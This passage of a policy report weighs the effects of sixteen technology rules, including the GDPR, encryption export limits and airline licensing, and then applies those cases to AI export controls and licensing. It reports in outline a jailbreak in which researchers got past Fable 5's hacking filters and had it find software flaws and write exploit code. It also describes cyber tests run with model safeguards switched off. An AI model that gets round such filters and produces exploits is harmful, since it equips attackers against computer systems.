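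The researchers then estimated users' long-run loss. In their model, the value of the whole selection of apps is roughly proportional to N^(1−σ), where N is the number of apps and σ measures how easily one app can replace another. If σ were 1, apps would be perfect substitutes and users would lose nothing when some disappeared. The researchers estimated σ at 0.36, so cutting the number of apps to 53 percent of its former level leaves 0.53^0.64, or about 67 percent, of the value. Their full calculation gives a loss of 32 percent.

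Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would clear out old apps, and it had never removed them on that scale in the store's ten years. On 29 March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, the Play Store lost 116,654 apps. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the number of apps in its store fell by about a tenth over the following quarters.

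This objection is strong for the apps that left. Janßen and colleagues point out that apps requesting sensitive data were almost twice as likely to disappear within a quarter (30 percent against 16 percent). But Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, so that pattern fits both explanations.

The objection is weaker for new apps, because launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's clear-out had no effect. Apple had started rejecting apps built from commercial templates in 2017, which may account for part of the fall there. Still, in the researchers' survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one they had already developed. The law probably reduced the number of new apps, but the estimate of a one-third loss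 to users assumes that the law caused the whole fall and that the fall is permanent.

Users are better off without some of the lost apps, because many apps in the Play Store were copies of popular ones with extra advertising trackers.

### Venture investment

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compares the change in start-up investment deals in Europe with the changes in the United States and the rest of the world. The data came from two investment databases, Crunchbase and VentureXpert, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*.

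The research group DCI reports the study's estimates as 26.1 percent fewer European deals a month and 33.8 percent less money per deal. If investors would otherwise have made 100 deals of $10 million each, they made about 74 deals of $6.6 million each, roughly half the total investment. The decline was largest for new ventures, data-dependent ventures and ventures that sell to consumers. It was much smaller between the law's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018. Both patterns would be expected if the law caused the decline.

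ITIF (2018) reported an early version of the study as showing that venture capital in EU technology firms had "fallen by more than 50 percent", but the study measured a gap between Europe and elsewhere, not an actual fall. American start-ups had an exceptionally good year in 2018, which widened the gap. If the law led investors to move money from Europe to America, the comparison also counts that money twice, as a European loss and an American gain. But American firms with European customers had to comply too, so in that respect the gap understates the law's effect. European start-ups raised record sums in 2021, during a worldwide boom, so any lasting damage is hard to see.

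*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after May 2018, especially in newer and data-related ventures. Some invested jointly with European firms instead, which made up part of the difference. In a later version of the paper, Jin and colleagues report that Americans also became less likely to lead a group of investors or to invest alone. This change could matter more than the lost money, because lead investors evaluate a young company and organise its funding.

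### Privacy gains and weak enforcement

These estimates do not include the value of privacy, which the law was meant to protect. There is evidence that privacy improved somewhat. Peukert and colleagues found a lasting fall in the use of suppliers' cookies, and suppliers began to disclose more about the data they collected. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50 to 44 percent, though part of that drop continued an earlier trend.

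Goldberg, one of Johnson's co-authors, explains in a Stanford policy brief that a website may record fewer visits either because fewer people came or because visitors refused to let it record them. The first would be an economic harm, while the second is what the law intended. Studies that rely on websites' own records have to separate the two.

People did not gain as much control as the law promised. In the first months, most sites that asked for consent offered an "OK" button but hid the option to refuse behind further menus, and many loaded suppliers' cookies before the visitor made a choice. Decarolis and Firullo's review of the law's economic effects concludes that its new rights only partly benefited people, who tire of consent requests and struggle to use their rights well. The American children's privacy act had a similar problem with parents, who helped their children get around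 it.

Weak enforcement made this worse. National regulators enforce the law, and one of them leads each cross-border case. For the big American firms, that is often the Irish regulator. In a 2020 survey, 21 of 30 national regulators said they lacked the staff, money or technical means they needed. The French regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies in December 2020, two and a half years after the law took effect.

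Most of the measurements were therefore taken while many firms were not fully obeying the law. Stricter enforcement would probably have increased both the privacy gain and the concentration. Johnson and colleagues checked two later dates when pressure to comply rose: the advertising industry's revision of its consent standard in autumn 2020 and a French deadline on cookies in spring 2021. Both times, websites dropped suppliers and concentration rose again.

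The GDPR reduced tracking somewhat, so it did not backfire on its own aim, but it also slightly entrenched Google. Whether it caused a larger harm elsewhere depends mostly on how many apps and start-ups were lost, and those estimates are large but uncertain.

### Proposals to simplify the law

Several official bodies now want changes to the GDPR. *The GDPR and International Trade* (2025), by the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, finds that the law increased trust but also raised compliance costs, created uncertainty and hurt European trade and productivity. The agency recommends revising the law.

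In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR, the rules on cookies and several newer laws, including the AI Act. The Commission expects it to save businesses €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed on their negotiating position for the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They would keep the current definition of personal data, clarify when data with names replaced by codes still count as personal, and change the rules on third-party cookies (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). They also want to make it easier to train AI on personal data. They still have to agree on a final text with the European Parliament, so none of this is law yet.

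The campaign group noyb calls the AI provisions a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Looser rules on AI training would most help the large platforms, because they already hold the most personal data. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, a submission to the negotiators, Berjon judges that a few of the Commission's provisions achieve real simplification, but that a larger number would work against its stated aims.

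## Which rules helped, which harmed, and what could have been seen in advance

The eight cases contain sixteen rules, which need to be judged separately because rules made together often turned out differently. Congress regulated airline entry and safety in one act in 1938, and passed Section 230 and the indecency ban in another in 1996.

Comparisons of this kind tend to make rules look worse than they were, because a firm's lost sales are easier to measure than the public's gains. Johnson (2023) reviewed studies of the GDPR in *Economic research on privacy regulation* and found that most documented harm to firms and few measured what people gained. One of those few, based on records from Microsoft's cloud service, found that by the law's second year European customers had cut the data they stored by 26 percent relative to American customers. In another, Polish students valued four of the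 new rights at about €6.50 a month. If everyone in the EU valued them equally, the benefit would be about €35 billion a year, but students' answers to hypothetical questions are a weak basis for such an estimate.

| Rule | Aim | Harm found | Benefit found | Who gained most | Evidence | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline entry and fare licences, US, 1938 | Stable service at reasonable fares | Fares 22 to 52% too high, 1969–74 | None clear | Airlines already flying | Strong | Congress repealed it in 1978 |
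| Airline safety certificates, US, 1938 | Fewer crashes | Cost of compliance | Fatal crashes now very rare, partly for other reasons | Passengers | Weak on size of effect | In force, often revised |
| Recombinant DNA containment, US, 1976 | Prevent new diseases | Delays of up to a few years | Safer everyday laboratory practice | Laboratories with secure rooms | Fair | NIH loosened it from 1978 |
| Embryo research and IVF licences, Britain, 1990 | Keep research within agreed limits | Slow approvals | Faster fall in twin and triplet births | Patients | Fair | In force; proposals to extend the 14-day limit |
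| Embryo research funding ban, US, 1980 and 1996 | Keep public money out | Slower research, less federal review | Public money stayed out | Opponents of the research | Fair | Congress renews it every year |
| GM crop approval, EU, 1990 | Protect health and the environment | Applications for field trials fell 76% in the halt | None measured | Possibly European pesticide makers | Fair | Lighter rules for some gene-edited plants from 2028 |
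| GM crop approval, US, 1986 | Protect health and the environment | Millions of dollars per trait; few minor crops | None measured | Large seed companies | Fair | A court restored the older rules in 2024 |
| Voluntary nanomaterial reports, Britain and US, 2006–08 | Gather evidence on risks | Possibly a later compulsory rule | Very little useful data | Nobody much | Strong | US rule made reporting compulsory in 2017 |
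| Encryption export limits, US, to 2000 | Delay strong encryption abroad | Over a third of trusted web servers open to attack in 2015 | Slower spread; intelligence value secret | Intelligence agencies | Strong on harm only | Government lifted most limits in 2000 |
| CoCom controls on hardware, 1949 | Keep technology from the Soviet bloc | None measured | Soviet computing lagged, partly for other reasons | Western armed forces | Weak | Ended in 1994 |
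| Satellite export licences, US, 1999 | Keep missile knowledge from China | About $600 million a year in lost sales, by companies' own estimate | None measured | European manufacturers | Fair | Largely reversed in 2014 |
| Indecency ban, US, 1996 | Protect children online | None; courts blocked it | None | Nobody | No test | Supreme Court struck it down in 1997 |
| Section 230, US, 1996 | Let websites moderate | Some victims have no remedy | Cheap early dismissal of lawsuits | Websites, the largest most | Fair | In force; courts disagree about its scope |
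| Ban on breaking digital locks, US, 1998 | Prevent illegal copying | One rival barred for 20 months; security research delayed | None measured | Manufacturers that use locks | Fair | In force, with exemptions every three years |
| Children's privacy act, US, 1998 | Give parents control of data | Children registered with false ages | Less tracking on children's sites | Sites that ban under-13s | Fair | Regulators revised the rule in 2025 |
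| GDPR, EU, 2018 | Give people control of data | Fewer new apps and start-up deals; Google's share rose slightly | Less tracking and data storage | Google, relative to its rivals | Strong for the first months | Amendments under negotiation |

Airline entry control is the only one of the sixteen rules that clearly worked against its own goal. One case is too few to test warning signs, so the counts below use a looser standard. A rule counts as harmful if good evidence links it to lasting damage, such as weaker competition, abandoned research or people left less protected, even if it also did good.

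By that standard, nine rules were harmful: airline entry, the embryo funding ban, crop approval in the EU and in the United States, the encryption and satellite controls, the ban on breaking digital locks, the children's privacy act and the GDPR. Six were not: airline safety, the recombinant DNA guidelines, British embryo licensing, the nanomaterial schemes, CoCom and Section 230. Even so, the nanomaterial schemes achieved almost nothing, and Section 230 hurt some people, including Kenneth Zeran. The count excludes the indecency ban because courts blocked it before anyone could see its effects.

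### The warning signs tested

| Warning sign | Harmful rules that had it (of 9) | Harmless rules that had it (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents can object to new entrants | 2: airline entry, digital locks | 0 |
| Nobody has the job of measuring results | 7: airline entry, embryo funding ban, EU crops, US crops, encryption, satellites, digital locks | 2: CoCom, Section 230 |
| Large fixed compliance cost at every size | 7: airline entry, EU crops, US crops, encryption, satellites, children's privacy, GDPR | 3: airline safety, recombinant DNA, CoCom |
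| People can copy the controlled thing or go abroad for it | 4: embryo funding ban, encryption, satellites, digital locks | 2: recombinant DNA, embryo licensing |
| A ban or funding cut leaves private activity unwatched | 2: embryo funding ban, children's privacy | 1: recombinant DNA |
| The rule targets a method instead of a danger | 3: EU crops, US crops, digital locks | 2: recombinant DNA, nanomaterials |
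| Fixed technical limit with no date for changing it | 1: encryption | 1: embryo licensing |
| The regulated people are the main supporters | 2: airline entry, US crops | 4: airline safety, recombinant DNA, embryo licensing, Section 230 |

Nine of the fifteen rules were harmful, so about 60 percent of the rules showing a given warning sign would be harmful even if the sign had no predictive value. A sign is useful only if that share is higher.

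Both rules that let incumbents object to newcomers were harmful. An airline could protest a rival's application, and a manufacturer that put a digital lock on its product could sue a company that sold compatible parts. Two rules are weak evidence, since two picked at random from the fifteen would both be harmful about a third of the time. A better reason to treat a rival's right to object as a warning sign is that the safety half of the 1938 act applied to the same airlines in the same years but gave rivals no say, and Pacific Southwest and Southwest obtained their safety certificates and flew.

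Seven harmful rules imposed a large fixed cost, but so did three harmless ones. Such a cost keeps firms out only if it is large compared with what they could earn, as it is for a lettuce breeder seeking approval but not for an airline seeking a safety certificate. It is therefore useful to estimate what a rule would cost the smallest firm or product that might want to enter. Legislators can correct this problem without repealing the rule, but doing so may take years. In June 2026, eight years after the GDPR took effect, the EU was moving to extend relief from some of the regulation's record-keeping duties to companies with up to 1,000 employees, according to Agence Europe's *New wave of EU simplifications for small mid-cap companies approved*.

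Seven harmful rules, and only two harmless ones, also had nobody responsible for measuring results. A sign unrelated to harm would match at least that well by chance about one time in eight, so with eight signs tested, one such match would not be surprising. The link is plausible, since officials who do not look for damage will be slow to repair it. But it is hard to judge fairly whether a rule had this sign. The Civil Aeronautics Board collected detailed figures from the airlines, which GAO later used to calculate the overcharge, but it had no duty to ask whether fares would have been lower without the Board.

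When people could copy a technology or go abroad for it, this mainly weakened rules meant to keep it from someone. American encryption limits and satellite licences failed to deny foreigners the technology because other countries sold it, while CoCom's members controlled most of the machines the Soviet bloc wanted. British patients can travel abroad for fertility treatment, but this hardly weakens a rule meant to supervise clinics in Britain. Vermeer, who compared four technologies, thinks physical things are much easier to govern than software or knowledge. Nuclear weapons, which are outside the eight cases, fit his view, since only ten of the dozens of countries that could have made or acquired them have done so.

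Support from the people being regulated was a misleading warning sign, since it was present for two harmful rules and four harmless ones. Stigler's theory would lead us to expect the opposite. But the biologists acted out of fear, and British doctors and scientists wanted licensing because the likely alternative was a ban. The airlines did want protection, as their request for control over entry showed. It seems better to judge a rule by its text than by who supports it.

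The remaining signs are too rare or too mixed to support much of a conclusion. The NIH guidelines applied to a method, joining DNA, and did little harm because NIH relaxed them as biologists learned more. The nanomaterial schemes applied to materials of a certain size and were voluntary. The 40-bit limit on encryption keys and the speed limits in the red flag laws became obsolete as machines improved, but the 14-day limit on embryo research did not. Limits based on what current machines can do should therefore have a set date for revision.

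Several of these entries are close calls, and some results depend on them. If Section 230 counted as harmful, ten of the fifteen rules (67 percent) would be harmful. Among rules with a large fixed cost, 70 percent would be harmful, so a large fixed cost would barely help predict harm. The result for incumbents' objections would not change.

### What people could see at the time

Most of the warning signs were visible in the text of the rule, and somebody usually pointed them out. The Commerce Department objected to airline certificates two years before Congress created them. The Ethics Advisory Board suggested in 1979 that federal involvement in IVF research could help prevent abuse. Diffie and Hellman warned in the 1970s that 56-bit keys were too short, and Samuelson criticised the ban on bypassing digital locks within a year of its passage. For the GDPR, Johnson names several people who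 foresaw a conflict between privacy rules and competition, including Julie Brill of the FTC in 2011, seven years before the law took effect.

Some such warnings were false alarms. Watson thought the recombinant DNA rules were a mistake, and many people expected the Cambridge ordinance to drive biotechnology out of the city. Defenders of the Civil Aeronautics Board predicted that flying would become less safe without it. Because people warned against both adopting rules and removing them, a legislator in 1976 or 1978 who heeded every warning would have done nothing.

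Some of the damage was much harder to foresee. In 1992 few people could have guessed that weak encryption would still be in web servers in 2015, fifteen years after the limits ended. The Europeans who defined a genetically modified organism in 1990 did not know about gene editing, and Congress wrote the children's privacy act six years before Facebook existed. Regulators knew from the beginning that crop approval would cost money, but the amount was harder to foresee, and twenty years after the American framework nobody had published a measurement of it.

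### Protective features

The same count works for features that ought to make a rule safer.

| Protective feature | Harmless rules that had it (of 6) | Harmful rules that had it (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| People from outside the field or agency judge the evidence | 3: airline safety, recombinant DNA, embryo licensing | 1: embryo funding ban |
| Substantial revision within five years | 3: airline safety, recombinant DNA, CoCom | 1: encryption |
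| Inspection | 2: airline safety, embryo licensing | 2: EU crops, US crops |
| Precautions matched to the estimated danger | 3: airline safety, recombinant DNA, CoCom | 3: US crops, encryption, GDPR |
| Sunset clause | 1: British nanomaterial scheme | 1: embryo funding ban |

Including outside members on oversight bodies worked best. The law requires the HFEA to have a lay chair, and NIH added nonscientists to its committee when it revised the guidelines in 1978. Neither these members nor the citizens on the Cambridge review board made the rules stricter in any way that held up useful work. The exception is the American Ethics Advisory Board, a safeguard that became an obstacle after the government let it lapse.

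Rules that were revised early also look good, but that may be partly because the technology proved harmless. NIH could relax its rules quickly because the danger turned out to be slight. The encryption limits also rose within five years, but more slowly than computers improved. Revisions therefore have to keep up with the technology, and officials need some reason to make them, whereas the NSA had an incentive not to raise the limits.

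Whether a rule matched precautions to danger did not determine whether it helped or harmed, because the harm usually had another source. American officials require more for a risky field trial than for a safe one, but a university still cannot afford the dossier. Similarly, inspection helped where the danger was careless practice, as in a clinic or an airline's workshop, but it could do nothing about rules that kept newcomers out.

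Sunset clauses are the most commonly proposed safeguard, but they are nearly absent from the eight cases. Where an expiry date did appear, its effect depended on what expired. The embryo funding ban is part of an annual spending law, so it lapses every year unless Congress renews it, and Congress always has. The Ethics Advisory Board's charter expired, but the rule requiring the board's approval did not. The exemptions to the ban on breaking digital locks expire, but the ban does not, so people who need an exemption must keep arguing for it, while the companies that benefit from the ban do not have to keep defending it.

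An expiry date can also force a decision that nobody is ready to make. In the late 1950s, the Airways Modernization Board, a temporary American government body, was modernising air traffic control under a law that would end the board in 1960. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower* notes that this set a deadline for creating the Federal Aviation Administration. Congress created the agency in 1958.

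### Research on expiry dates

The usual argument for a sunset clause is that it shifts the burden of proof, because a rule's supporters have to win again to keep it. *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005), a study by RAND Europe and Potsdam University of experience in nine countries and the EU, found that expiry dates and compulsory reviews had done little to reduce regulatory burdens. An approaching date alerts the officials, politicians and interest groups who wanted the rule, and they know the subject and already work together, while people who want less regulation in general have no such allies. The reviews also tend to assess whether the rule serves its purpose and ignore the cost of complying with it, so Wegrich and colleagues recommend including this cost in every review.

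Their account fits the embryo funding ban and resembles Stigler's explanation of why small groups with a lot at stake beat the public. But expiry dates do not always fail. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, examined temporary laws in Israel's parliament. These laws had grown from 3.5 percent of all new laws in the first parliament to 15.4 percent in the nineteenth, and most of those he studied had expired. He did not find support for the theory that parliaments use temporary laws to experiment and learn, the use that matters for new technology.

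A much more favorable estimate comes from the American states, many of which adopted sunset laws after Colorado did in 1976. Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt compared states over about sixty years. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt's report for the Archbridge Institute, links adopting such a law to a rise of about 27 percent in output per person, or roughly $9,000, within ten years.

This is very hard to believe. Texas has one of the best-known sunset systems, and Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) puts the system's total savings at $1.1 billion since 1985. Spread over forty years, that is roughly a dollar a year for each Texan. Closing a bad agency has effects beyond the state budget, but for the estimate to be right, the budget savings would have to be a tiny part of the total. Quandt says that a subset of states drives the average, the estimate shrinks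 when he leaves out states without a good match, and some groups of states show losses. States that adopted sunsets in the 1970s may have grown for other reasons, such as the oil boom.

Most state sunset laws put agencies up for renewal, and the gains faded after about five years, which Quandt attributes to a one-time clearing out of the worst. Tennessee instead makes each new administrative rule expire within a year unless the legislature renews it. *New Research*, published by the Cicero Institute, where Quandt works, reports a gain there of about $3,000 per person compared with a weighted mix of similar states. One state is thin evidence, and the institute campaigns for such laws. Still, what happened to the embryo ban is consistent with the paper's conclusion that an expiry date works only if people believe the rule might expire.

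Renewal also has a drawback, because interest groups have to lobby each time a temporary law comes up for renewal instead of just once. Gersen, a legal scholar, points out that this changes how well concentrated interests can lobby for favours and how much legislators can extract from them in return. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes state reviews as a bargaining tool that legislatures use against the executive.

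### Research on planned revision

Another approach is to keep the rule and schedule its revision. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that both gathered new evidence about a rule and used it to change the rule. Of the 32 initiatives they collected, mostly in health, safety and the environment, only five did both. They could not confirm that six of the promised review cycles had taken place. Some agencies changed rules without studying them. The highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used them to adjust a rule.

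The five successes were air pollution limits, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The air pollution programme is the most developed. Congress required the EPA to review the science behind each limit every five years. The EPA usually missed the deadline, and sometimes started only after a lawsuit. Even so, the reviews changed which particles the agency measured. It first measured all airborne particles, then switched to those under 10 thousandths of a millimetre when studies linked small particles to disease, and later added a limit for those under 2.5 thousandths.

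In aviation, accidents trigger the review. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil crash and recommends changes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the rules. Congress made the board fully independent in a law that took effect in 1975, after cargo doors on some DC-10 airliners had failed in flight and critics had accused the FAA of resisting the board's advice. By 2010 the board had issued well over 10,000 recommendations for all kinds of transport, and the authorities had adopted more than 80 percent of them.

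In all five programmes, the people who judge the evidence are separate from the people who change the rule. Outsiders usually imposed this arrangement, and no agency had eagerly asked for it. McCray and colleagues think officials dislike it because changing their minds makes them look weak and because a rule that may soon be softened is hard to enforce. They also suspect that firms prefer a stable rule, even a poor one. Their best argument for the arrangement is that nobody pays to study a question the government has closed for good, so a fixed date for reopening it creates demand for evidence. EMBO's experiment on the infectiousness of recombinant DNA is a small example.

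A wider survey supports this up to a point. In *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener report that at least 40 American statutes require periodic reviews and that agencies carry them out inconsistently. Agencies do better when the statute gives an exact interval, such as every five years, and the most successful programmes have expert committees to advise them. Bennear and Wiener found that the intervals usually have no stated reason. They would make reviews more frequent where knowledge changes fast, but would not review every rule, because reviews take staff time and unsettle the people who must comply.

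Governments do not always follow that advice. A 2025 presidential order directed American energy agencies to add conditional expiry dates to all the existing energy regulations it covered, according to Resources' *If/Then*. The order lists laws from the Federal Power Act of 1935 to the Energy Policy Act of 2005, including the Atomic Energy Act.

### How much eight cases can support

The sixteen rules amount to fewer than sixteen independent examples. Three are export controls that American officials ran or led, and four came from Congress within less than three years. If the same way of thinking produced several of them, their agreement is weaker evidence. Whoever marks the signs also already knows how each rule turned out, and is tempted to find a warning in the text of a rule that went wrong. That risk is greatest for vague signs such as unmeasured results.

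Another problem is that so many lessons are possible that some will fit the cases by chance. Marchant and colleagues drew fifteen lessons from three technologies. Our eight signs form 28 possible pairs, and at least one pair is bound to fit. For example, five of the six rules that combined a large fixed cost with no measurement of results were harmful, and the sixth was CoCom, whose benefits are uncertain. This pattern would be a good rule of thumb if someone had proposed it before looking at the cases.

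The proportions do not apply to rules in general either, because famous cases are a skewed sample. Many routine technical standards have a fixed cost and no review date but cause little trouble, so treating those features as warning signs would produce many more false alarms among all rules than among these eight cases.

Comparisons within a single case are better evidence than any of the counts because they hold more things constant. The same airlines flew under entry control and under safety certification. The same law on digital locks applied to Sony BMG's customers and Lexmark's rivals. Cambridge and Somerville dealt with the same industry, but only Cambridge had settled rules. It is reasonable to conclude from such comparisons that letting incumbents contest entry is dangerous, and that a cost has to be judged against the smallest likely entrant.

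A proper test of the other signs would draw a few hundred rules at random from one decade of a complete register, such as the Federal Register, where American agencies publish their rules. One group would mark the signs from each rule's original text without knowing the outcome, and another would judge the harm. Judging the harm would be the hardest part, because for most rules nobody collected the figures needed to do it.

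## How the cases are used in arguments about AI rules

Opponents of export controls on AI usually cite encryption. Opponents of licensing cite the airline board, and people who want AI researchers to pause cite Asilomar. In June 2026, the American government barred foreigners from using two AI models, which provided a real test of the encryption comparison.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that blocked most requests related to hacking. Researchers at Amazon found a way round the filters, a jailbreak, and got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

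The Commerce Department's letter arrived on the afternoon of 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious Amazon's discovery was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account. He said that the jailbreak gave users something like a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy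 professionals. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that all eight other models it tested could produce the same exploit code, including one from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government has published no evidence against it, and nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the order to be lifted.

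On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had built a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The Commerce Secretary said he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises, which included reporting malicious activity to the government (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

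### Where the encryption comparison holds

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run a copy. Some laboratories, including Moonshot and Alibaba in China, publish the weights of many of their models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) rightly says such models "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", because once someone abroad has downloaded the weights, export licensing is as useless as it was against Zimmermann's PGP.

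Anthropic, however, keeps its weights on its own servers and sends users only the answers. It cut off access worldwide within hours, which nobody could have done with PGP. Restrictions on hosted models are also easier to remove. Export-grade encryption stayed in web servers for fifteen years after the limits ended, whereas Anthropic could change its filter for every user at once.

Hosting a model still leaves rivals one way to copy some of its abilities, which AI researchers call distillation. A rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this.

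Foreigners could also get elsewhere everything the encryption controls tried to deny them. Whether the same is true of AI depends on how far downloadable models trail the best hosted ones. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 British and American government institutes tested the hacking skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a browser component on which the model gained full control, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 |
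| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attacks completed in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got these results. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

This gap is real but amounts to only months. A Chinese start-up quoted by Gordon (2026) put itself three to six months behind the best models. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Withholding a hosted model from foreigners therefore works for about half a year, until they can download something similar. A government could do the same with each new model as long as American laboratories stay ahead. The June order was a poor use of that power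 if Anthropic is right that a Chinese model could already do what alarmed the government.

The order may also have encouraged foreign substitutes, as the satellite controls did. The day after the order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released a downloadable model and advertised that no government could cut off access to it. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) treat this and two similar launches as responses to the order. Training a model takes more than a day, so the order can only have affected the timing and the advertising. The French president's warning that Europe could not build on models that might vanish overnight matters more, but it will take years to see whether European buyers act on it.

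EFF, which fought the encryption controls in the 1990s, argues that the First Amendment protects access to AI models as it protects code. That argument would be strongest for a researcher who wanted to publish a model's weights, as Bernstein wanted to publish his program, but Anthropic was selling a service and did not want to publish anything. A narrower legal objection seems more promising. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that export rules cover the release of technology, and that someone who uses Fable never sees its weights or code. The letter also applied to all foreigners, although it relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The government lifted the order before any court ruled on these points.

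### The chip controls

Advanced AI chips are physical goods that few companies can make, so they have more in common with the machines that CoCom controlled. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule that would limit chip sales to most other countries and, for the first time, control exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025. It later allowed Nvidia to sell one strong chip, the H200, to China with a 25 percent tariff.

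Graylin and Rosenwasser call the chip controls a cautionary tale because the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed while they were in force. But the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls. They also report that Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service for switching between models, rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to about 61 percent among the top models in 2026. Price could explain much of this rise. Gordon found that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, charged $3.48 for an amount of output that cost $50 from Fable 5, so popularity on OpenRouter is weak evidence of which models are most capable.

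Supporters have evidence that the controls limit Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in its sample and China had 15 percent. The sample covered at most a fifth of the world's total, and American companies would have spent heavily on chips even without the controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that cheaper training does not make chips less important, because laboratories spend the savings on training better models. The argument is sound, though he runs a competitor of the firms the controls restrict.

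*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (Chatham House, 2026) criticizes the controls but accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power. It objects that smuggling is widespread and that DeepSeek made up for weaker chips with better methods. The Center for a New American Security, which supports controls, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That range is so wide that it is hard to tell how well the controls keep chips out.

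Another worry is that export controls could lead foreign buyers to switch to substitutes. After Washington approved limited H200 sales, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying the chips so that they would use domestic ones. The obvious precedent is Alcatel, which built satellites without American parts, although advanced chips are harder to replace.

The chip controls look more like CoCom than like the encryption limits. They have reduced the computing power available to Chinese laboratories but kept them no more than some months behind, and nobody has a good estimate of where the laboratories would be without the controls. According to Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, regulators who control an emerging technology must by law consider its development abroad, the effect on American development, and whether the control will work. The State Department, by contrast, could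 ignore foreign availability when it licensed encryption. Cremean thinks hardware controls bring limited benefits and many controls on AI software would be ineffective.

### Would licensing protect the leading laboratories?

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. In June 2026, two days before the order against his company, Amodei called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and AI research done by AI. He also wanted the government to have the power to block models that failed. It is natural to compare market leaders who ask for licensing with the airlines in 1937.

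The airline certificates did so much damage because newcomers had to prove a public need, which existing airlines could contest. Amodei's proposal has no such test, so any number of laboratories could pass, just as any number of airlines can pass a safety inspection. China offers some evidence that requiring approval before release need not close a market. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 AI models had completed the compulsory Chinese filing by the end of 2025. The Civil Aeronautics Board, by contrast, let no newcomer onto the main routes. The Chinese process also enforces censorship, however, and the figure does not count developers who gave up.

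The tests would still be a fixed compliance cost, trivial for a laboratory that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model but not for a start-up that cheaply adapts an existing one. Near the frontier, the price of computing power keeps out far more firms than testing would. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. A licence harms competition most if it also applies to cheap models.

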